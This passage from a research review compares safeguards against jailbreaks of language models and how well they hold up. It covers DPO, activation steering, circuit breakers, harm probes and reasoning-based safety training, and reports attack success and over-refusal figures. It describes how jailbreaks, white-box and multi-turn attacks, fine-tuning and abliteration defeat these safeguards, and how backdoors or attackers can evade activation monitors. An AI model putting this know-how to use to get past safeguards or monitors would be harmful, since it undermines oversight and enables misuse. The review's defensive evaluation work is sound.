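The tests of the other internal methods have similar problems. Chua and colleagues ran CAST with the settings from its software demonstration, using the same layers and strength on both models. Their description includes a refusal vector but no condition vector, the part of CAST that should spare harmless prompts. For circuit breakers, the Llama settings had little effect on Qwen, so they trained longer with a stronger rerouting loss and also tried another pair of layers. None of this brought the attack score below 50.9.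 Zou and colleagues had much better results on Mistral, so rerouting can work outside the Llama family. Qwen may be a harder case, or it may need settings nobody has found yet.

Chua and colleagues repeated HARC's training with three random seeds and got similar results each time. They trained every other method once.

### Larger models

The only comparison on models of about 70 billion parameters is between HARC and no safeguard. Each cell gives the result before training, then after.

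| Test | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR score | 78.5 → 0.8 | 60.5 → 4.7 |
| Persuasion score | 78.8 → 0.5 | 64.7 → 9.5 |
| DeepInception score | 21.3 → 0.0 | 20.8 → 1.3 |
| CodeAttack score | 68.8 → 24.2 | 63.2 → 43.8 |
| XSTest refusals (%) | 4.8 → 6.5 | 0.4 → 3.5 |
| CoCoNot refusals (%) | 2.0 → 7.4 | 2.7 → 14.8 |
| General ability | 79.3 → 79.5 | 79.8 → 78.5 |

The protection clearly carries over to larger models, except against CodeAttack. CoCoNot refusals rose more than threefold on Llama and more than fivefold on Qwen, although Chua and colleagues say that over-refusal stays close to its original level. Before training, the average attack score was higher for the larger Llama model (61.8 at 70 billion parameters, 43.0 at 8 billion) but lower for the larger Qwen model (52.3, compared with 63.2 for the smaller one), so their claim that larger models are easier to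 jailbreak holds only for Llama. The results don't include DPO or refusal text at this size, so they can't show whether HARC keeps its advantage over refusal training.

### DPO against steering

Guan and colleagues matched the data more carefully, giving every method the same 5,406 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO trained the model to prefer the safe answers. The three steering methods used the pairs to work out how to change the hidden states without changing the weights.

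- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average hidden state at the end of the unsafe answers from the average at the end of the safe ones, and adds the resulting direction while the model writes.
- Probe-based steering trains a linear probe to separate the two kinds of answer and adds the direction of the probe's weights.
- Flow-based steering trains a small neural network to move hidden states from the unsafe group towards the safe one in three small steps, so the change depends on the hidden state.

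They then ran AIM and refusal suppression on 313 harmful requests. Each cell gives the ASR for AIM, the ASR for refusal suppression, and the share of safe XSTest prompts refused, all in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 34.9 / 47.6 | 16.6 / 29.7 / 10.8 | 23.3 / 21.7 / 3.2 |
| DPO | 1.3 / 0.3 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 8.8 | 6.7 / 4.8 / 5.2 |
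| CAA | 81.8 / 34.9 / 50.0 | 16.6 / 31.0 / 10.8 | 23.6 / 21.4 / 4.4 |
| Probe-based | 82.7 / 34.9 / 46.0 | 16.6 / 30.4 / 10.8 | 23.3 / 21.4 / 4.0 |
| Flow-based | 65.2 / 25.6 / 63.2 | 15.3 / 14.4 / 14.8 | 11.8 / 19.5 / 6.4 |

DPO had the lowest ASR on both attacks with all three models. Averaged over the models, it raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%, but the smallest model accounts for nearly all of the increase. On Llama, DPO stopped every attack and slightly reduced over-refusal. Flow-based steering had lower over-refusal than DPO only on the smallest model.

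CAA and probe-based steering changed almost nothing. Both added a vector of length one, which may be too weak, but a wider search over layers and strengths didn't make them effective. On Llama, adding the CAA vector at layer 16 with four times the strength made the model more compliant in general, raising ASR from 38.8% to 61.8% and cutting over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%. If many of the safe answers in the data were helpful replies rather than refusals, steering towards them could also steer the model away from refusing.

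The experiment therefore doesn't test the refusal direction, which comes from different data and a different token position. Also, none of the three methods used a harm detector to decide when to steer. The results are evidence against steering with these vectors on every prompt, but they provide little evidence about steering only after a detector flags harm.

Flow-based steering could have done somewhat better with a different choice of layer. Guan and colleagues chose the layer from four candidates in the second half of each model. On Llama they later tried layer 8, which was not a candidate, and the ASR for AIM fell from 15.3% to 7.7%, with less over-refusal. DPO's ASR was still lower, at 0%.

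DPO and steering did little damage to general ability, except that flow-based steering cut the smallest model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.6% to 43.2%. The two larger models scored slightly higher on MMLU with flow-based steering than without it.

### Data quantity and quality

Steering might have an advantage when a developer has only a few examples. Guan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B using refusal suppression, an attack that succeeded 34.9% of the time without a safeguard. Their filtered data contains only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, while the unfiltered data also includes pairs whose answers are both safe or both unsafe.

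| Training pairs | DPO, filtered | Flow-based, filtered | DPO, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% | 34.6% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 31.4% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% | 26.3% |
| 5,406 (filtered) or 5,000 (unfiltered) | 0.3% | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| 63,094 | – | – | 9.9% |

Flow-based steering outperformed DPO with up to 500 filtered pairs, then stopped improving while DPO kept improving to near zero. Data quality mattered a great deal for DPO, which did far better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with all 63,094 unfiltered ones. CAA and probe-based steering stayed within about a point of the unprotected model whatever data they used.

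Steering's advantage over DPO when data is scarce may come from the training schedule. DPO went through the data twice in batches of 256, so with 100 pairs it updated the weights only about two times. The flow network went through the data ten times in batches of 4 to 8, which gave it well over 100 updates. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the training settings fixed, so the number of updates varied with the amount of data. DPO might do better with 100 pairs if it trained for longer, though it might also overfit.

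### Transfer between kinds of harm

A safeguard trained on one kind of harm has to work on others, because developers can't anticipate every misuse. Guan and colleagues trained each method on general safety data or on a single category and tested every combination, with three random seeds. The table gives the ASR of refusal suppression on Llama-3.1-8B after DPO.

| Tested on | No training | Trained on general data | Trained on cybercrime | Trained on physical harm | Trained on toxicity |
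|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

DPO transferred well across types of harm. Training on insults and other toxic content cut the success rate of physical-harm attacks from 40.0% to 16.0%, nearly as much as training on physical harm did. Oddly, the model trained on cybercrime resisted cybercrime requests less well than the models trained on other types of harm. It had 787 training pairs, while the others had 1,500, so it also received about half as many updates. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO with the cybercrime pairs gave no protection.

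Flow-based steering transferred less well. On Llama, training it on general data reduced the success rate of cybercrime attacks only to 48.3%. On Qwen2.5-14B, training it on cybercrime raised the success rate of these attacks from 37.3% to 42.8%. These results count against the idea that an internal method generalises better because it acts on harm itself. A direction or mapping computed from one kind of harm can be as narrow as a set of refusal examples, and in these tests it was narrower.

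### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The two studies' results differ most clearly for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. After DPO, the model refused 48.8% of safe XSTest prompts in the tests by Chua and colleagues and 8.8% in those by Guan and colleagues. The judges probably didn't cause this difference, because they gave almost the same refusal rate for the original model (10.9% and 10.8%). Both groups also took their training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and required each pair to have one safe and one unsafe answer.

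The training also differed. Chua and colleagues used 3,000 pairs once, in small batches. Guan and colleagues used 5,406 pairs twice, in batches eight times as large, so they made about half as many updates. Neither study shows which of these differences matters, but the fivefold gap between these two reasonable versions of DPO is larger than most gaps between methods in either study. With the milder version, HARC would have scored 3.5% on XSTest against DPO's 8.8%, a useful but much smaller advantage.

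The broader conclusions are compatible, because the studies tested different uses of internal signals. HARC changes the weights and includes written refusals, so it is partly refusal training. The methods in the other study change only the hidden states while the model runs. Both studies found that the steering methods they tested were weak. For example, CAST lowered the attack score on Llama only from 43.0 to 35.5. In Guan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, DPO combined with a detector that blocks harmful answers had a lower attack success rate than DPO alone. The evidence therefore favours adding an internal signal to refusal training over replacing refusal training with one.

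Both studies are limited because they didn't adapt their attacks to the protected models. Guan and colleagues used two fixed jailbreak templates. Chua and colleagues took their attack prompts from sets that other researchers had released, so they didn't run PAIR to reword its requests against each protected model. A method can do well on such prompts because they no longer suit the model it has changed.

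### Stronger kinds of refusal training

DPO and training on refusal text are old baselines. Developers now also train models to reason about safety before they answer, or to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. Both techniques aim to reduce over-refusal, where HARC had its clearest advantage.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, describe a method called TARS. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B lightly on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

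1 − (the highest harm score that a moderation system gives the answer)

with full reward if that score is below 0.1. For a harmless prompt, a second model rates how well the answer does the task. The harmless prompts include some that sound harmful, because training only on harmful ones taught the model to refuse everything without thinking about it.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of TARS with other kinds of refusal training meets most of the conditions for a fair test. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning without reasoning used the same prompts as TARS and similar computation. The researchers also varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, which gives a curve of safety against over-refusal instead of a single point, and they optimised most of the attacks directly on each model. TARS had the best trade-off, and its hidden states separated harmful from harmless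 prompts more clearly than those of models trained without reasoning or reinforcement learning. So training that rewards only the text can also strengthen the model's internal signal of harm.

Kim and colleagues report that TARS also had a better trade-off than circuit breakers on 8-billion-parameter models. The base models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods, but the difference probably didn't favour TARS. Guan and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used for TARS was easier to attack than Llama-3.1-8B with both of their jailbreaks, and refused far more harmless prompts. A drawback of TARS is that the model has to write out its reasoning before each answer, which rerouting doesn't require.

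Reasoning-based training has its own trade-offs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, another preference method, on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The goal was refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method achieved all three.

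OpenAI's alternative, safe completions, gives up the choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full when the wording was neutral, but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. Safe-completion training instead scores each answer for safety s and helpfulness h, both between 0 and 1, and uses the reward

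r = h × s

A fully unsafe answer gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might have a safety score of s = 1 and a helpfulness score of h = 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. A slightly unsafe answer with s = 0.6 and h = 0.9 would get 0.54, so whether the refusal gets the higher reward depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, but they measured helpfulness only on safe answers. The two helpfulness averages therefore cover different sets of answers. The comparison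 is well controlled, but it covers only two kinds of output training and doesn't test an internal gate.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) has the same gap. It trains a model to draft an answer in its reasoning and check it before replying, and compares this method with 13 alternatives. One is a reconstruction of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about a written safety policy. The alternatives it names also include text classifiers and safety prompts, but no method that reads or changes hidden states.

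Some methods combine the two approaches. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, fine-tuned an adapter on written reasoning and target answers, and used a harm probe to control how strongly the adapter acts. Researchers have also trained models to treat a jailbreak like the plain request inside it, by matching either the text of the answers or the hidden states. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that, in earlier tests on Gemma and Gemini models, matching the text made models modestly more robust to jailbreaks than matching hidden states did. It also notes that circuit breakers and activation steering have had little testing on reasoning models. None of these studies compares HARC or a blocking probe with safe completions on the same base model, so we don't know whether an internal gate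 still reduces over-refusal when the refusal training is as good as safe completions.

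## Testing against adaptive attackers and later fine-tuning

A safeguard that stops a published set of jailbreaks may still fail against someone who studies it and keeps trying. It may also weaken after release, because companies often fine-tune models for new tasks. Chua and colleagues left attacks designed to defeat HARC to future work, but they found that fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly undo HARC's protection.

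### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

Besides using prompts that may no longer suit the retrained model, tests on fixed attack sets tend to give each prompt a single attempt. If every attempt at a request has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. So if a safeguard lowers the ASR on single attempts from 10% to 1%, someone who makes 400 attempts will still almost certainly succeed.

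Real attempts aren't fully independent, which can greatly change how often repeated attempts succeed. An ASR of 1% might mean that every request has a 1% chance of success, or that one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. With 400 attempts per request, an attacker would get answers to 98% of the requests in the first case but only 1% in the second. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two.

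*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two figures for its automated attacks: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. For biological and chemical weapons, fewer than half of the scenarios had a successful attempt. In the other domains, which included cyberattacks and influence operations, a persistent search still found a working attack in most scenarios.

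More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful, then 100 attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even if the attack never works. A search that stops at the first apparent success may therefore miss a real one. An ordinary chat model may also refuse to assess harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as the judge.

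### What the attacker knows

PAIR adapts its wording to the target model but uses no information about a separate detector. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) reserves the word "adaptive" for attackers who exploit knowledge of the detector. Some of these attackers can also submit text to the detector and see its decision, but the study tests only those who know how it works and have no access to it. Assuming no access is optimistic for a system that replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal, because users can often tell when the detector has fired.

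Stronger attacks have overturned some of the early results. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit-breaker models using a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* notes, citing earlier research, that attackers can get around defences based on hidden states by optimising against them. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that attacks that develop over several turns of conversation are also highly effective against circuit breakers.

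In the original tests by Zou and colleagues, the same kind of white-box attack had succeeded less than a sixth of the time. Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious of such low rates because, in other areas of machine learning, an attacker with this much freedom should always succeed. A low success rate can mean the safeguard is strong or the attack is weak, so testers should first check that the attack works in cases where it should succeed.

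The 100% result matters most for models whose weights are public. Users of a hosted chatbot can send only text, images or files, so they can't run this attack directly. The multi-turn result is more worrying for a hosted service, because holding a conversation requires no special access.

### What defenders can do about it

One response to adaptive attackers is to read several layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone trains into a model to cause unwanted behaviour. The simulated attacker knew exactly how the detector worked and trained the backdoor to avoid it. An attacker can easily suppress the signal at one fixed layer, but this detector combined the signals from all layers and still caught every triggered input at the mildest of three levels of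 evasion pressure. The result supports using several layers, but it is only modest evidence about jailbreaks, where the attacker changes the prompt and not the model.

If the detector reads the answer as well as the request, the attacker has to disguise both. Measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that this would help more against PAIR than against CodeAttack. In a long conversation, the detector also needs to read the earlier turns, since no single message has to look harmful.

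A separate classifier that reads the text also helps if the same attacks don't get past both detectors. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built held up well against paid attackers, but the attackers could not inspect its weights or scores.

Developers can also limit what attackers learn by keeping the detector's weights and exact scores private. Activation watermarking makes the monitor depend on a secret key, so a copy built with a different key will behave somewhat differently. These protections don't help if the developer publishes the model and the detector together.

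### Whether the harm signal survives fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harm score at the end of the message hardly changed. Latent Guard uses this score, so it would still have flagged the requests.

They limit this claim to the narrow kind of fine-tuning they tested. The models themselves generated the training answers with refusal suppressed, so learning to give those answers may have required only a small change. The result also covers only harmful requests. A detector is useful after fine-tuning only if harmless requests still score low, because higher scores could cause many false alarms.

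Zhao and colleagues saw similarly little change in the refusal signal, which is odd for a model that has stopped refusing. Asif and Amiri found the opposite. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just 10 harmful examples, harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions less, the directions themselves moved, and ASR rose. To measure the movement, they took k refusal directions from the original model (the columns of B₀) and k from the fine-tuned one (the columns of Bₜ), and computed

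drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. With a single direction, this is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the old direction and the new one, so a rotation of 60 degrees gives a drift of 0.5.

The two studies may disagree because Zhao and colleagues compare whole hidden states, whereas Asif and Amiri look at a few directions. Suppose a hidden state changes from (10, 1) to (10, 0), and refusal depends only on the second number. The refusal signal has disappeared, but the two states still have a cosine similarity of 0.995. This would explain the conflict over refusal, though nobody has tested it. It would not overturn the finding about harmfulness, which Asif and Amiri did not measure.

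Their method, RefusalGuard, tries to prevent this damage. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning objective,

‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h and h′ are the hidden state before and after the learned change, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If fine-tuning moves a hidden state by (3, 4) and refusal lies along the first number, the penalty is 3² = 9, while the movement of 4 costs nothing. RefusalGuard kept ASR close to the original models' level and still let them learn the new task. It protects a company that wants to avoid accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the training can leave the penalty out.

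### Whether trained safeguards survive

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned several protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and measured the attack success rate during training. After about 160 examples, HARC behaved like the unprotected model. A model trained on refusal text took roughly the same number. Circuit breakers kept some of their protection until about 400 examples. RepBend's attack success rate stayed at zero, but only because the model refused almost everything.

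The paper attributes HARC's fragility to its narrow design. HARC changes hidden states mainly along the harmfulness and refusal directions, so an attacker has little to undo. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why training on refusal text, which isn't limited to those directions, failed just as quickly.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove a safeguard. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* tested this by fine-tuning its probe-trained Llama 3 models, and the original Llama 3 for comparison, on 400 conversations, varying the share that were harmful. The models' answers to the same 40 harmful prompts as before were again scored from 0 to 1.

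| Llama 3 8B version | Before fine-tuning | After harmless data only | After 20% harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with ordinary refusal training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained against 16 continuously updated probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Trained against 16 probes, refitted from scratch at each step | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations removed the probe-trained safety almost completely but left the ordinary refusals intact. When 20% of the conversations were harmful, neither kind of safety training remained effective, although the model trained against updated probes was somewhat less harmful than the original.

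This comparison between probe training and refusal training is unfair because the researchers removed refusal from Llama 3 before the probe training, which lasted at most 50 steps, while the original model kept all of Meta's safety training. They suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small adapter that holds the new behaviour. Another possibility is that the harmless conversations taught the models to give coherent, helpful answers again. Many of the probe-trained models' safe responses were incoherent or only appeared to comply, and training on ordinary conversations would make such responses less likely.

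The same models did much better against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusal directions. Abliteration raised the original Llama 3's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The scores of three of the four models trained against refitted probes rose by 0.18 to 0.22. However, the editing tool chose among possible edits by counting refusals, and the models trained against updated probes almost never refuse explicitly. The test therefore doesn't show how they would fare against an attack designed for them.

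### How much of the loss is specific to DPO

The harmless fine-tuning in Guan and colleagues' blocking tests also shows how much protection each method loses on its own. The figures are attack success rates averaged over three models.

| Method | AIM, before → after | Refusal suppression, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% |
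| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% |

DPO had the largest increase under AIM, from 2.7% to 43.6%, and Guan and colleagues conclude that its safety can degrade badly. But the models with no added safeguard got worse by nearly as much, so most of the increase probably reflects damage to the models' existing safety training. DPO's advantage over the models with no added safeguard shrank only from 38.4 to 29.9 percentage points under AIM, and from 27.1 to 24.5 under refusal suppression.

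By the same measure, flow-based steering's advantage rose from 10.3 to 13.3 points under AIM and fell from 9.0 to 3.6 under refusal suppression. So steering didn't consistently withstand fine-tuning better than DPO, and DPO had the lower ASR throughout. Refitting the steering to the fine-tuned model might have helped. DPO's over-refusal also fell, from 27.7% to 17.5%, which suggests that fine-tuning made the models generally more compliant.

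### Reading a signal or training a link

These results suggest that a harm signal that a detector only reads may survive fine-tuning better than a link to refusal trained into a small adapter. A plausible reason is that training a model to comply rewards different answers but doesn't penalize representing harm, which the model may need to do to understand the request. This explanation no longer applies if the attacker also trains the model to evade the detector.

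This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which put both kinds of safeguard through the same fine-tuning. Blocking worked after benign fine-tuning in Guan and colleagues' tests, but their probe read the hidden states of a separate model that had not been fine-tuned. Adapter size can't be the whole explanation either. The circuit-breaker adapter that Chua and colleagues used on Llama had half the rank of HARC's, and so about half as many trainable parameters, yet it lasted longer. Llama 3's original refusals are also a trained link, and they survived fine-tuning on harmless data. How much safeguard training there was, or how broadly it changed the model, may matter more than whether it used an adapter.

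Which safeguard is more durable also depends on what the attacker controls.

| Attacker's access | Detector outside the model | Link trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Keeps running; the attacker must evade it | Stays in place; the attacker must find prompts that bypass it |
| Fine-tuning through the provider's service | Keeps running, but may need recalibration | Fine-tuning can weaken or remove it |
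| A copy of the weights | The attacker can simply not run it | The attacker can remove it with further training |

An external detector is most useful when the provider lets customers fine-tune a model but still runs it on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the probe, the blocking rule and any steering code without training anything. Removing a trained link between recognizing harm and refusing takes further training, although a few hundred examples may be enough.

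### A testing checklist

A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard will last should test at least the following.

- Test the strongest access that a real attacker could have. For a hosted model, this includes seeing which answers the system blocks. For public weights, it includes fine-tuning and running the model without its external safeguards.
- Let the attack adapt to the whole system, including the detector and the response to an alarm. Run it on the unprotected model as well, to confirm that it is strong enough to be informative.
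- Make many attempts at each request. Report the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the share of requests that the attacker eventually broke.
- Include conversations with several turns, and judge the conversation as a whole. A harmful answer may be spread over several messages.
- Measure the judge's error rates on answers that people have labelled, and have a person read every success that a long search reports.
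- Measure over-refusal and general ability alongside ASR every time.
- Fine-tune on harmless data like the data customers will use, with several random seeds. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, repeat the test with some harmful examples. Give the unprotected model and an ordinary refusal-trained model the same fine-tuning.
- After fine-tuning, test the detector with its old weights and threshold before refitting it. If it works only after refitting, the hidden states still contain the harm signal, but the safeguard would have failed in use.
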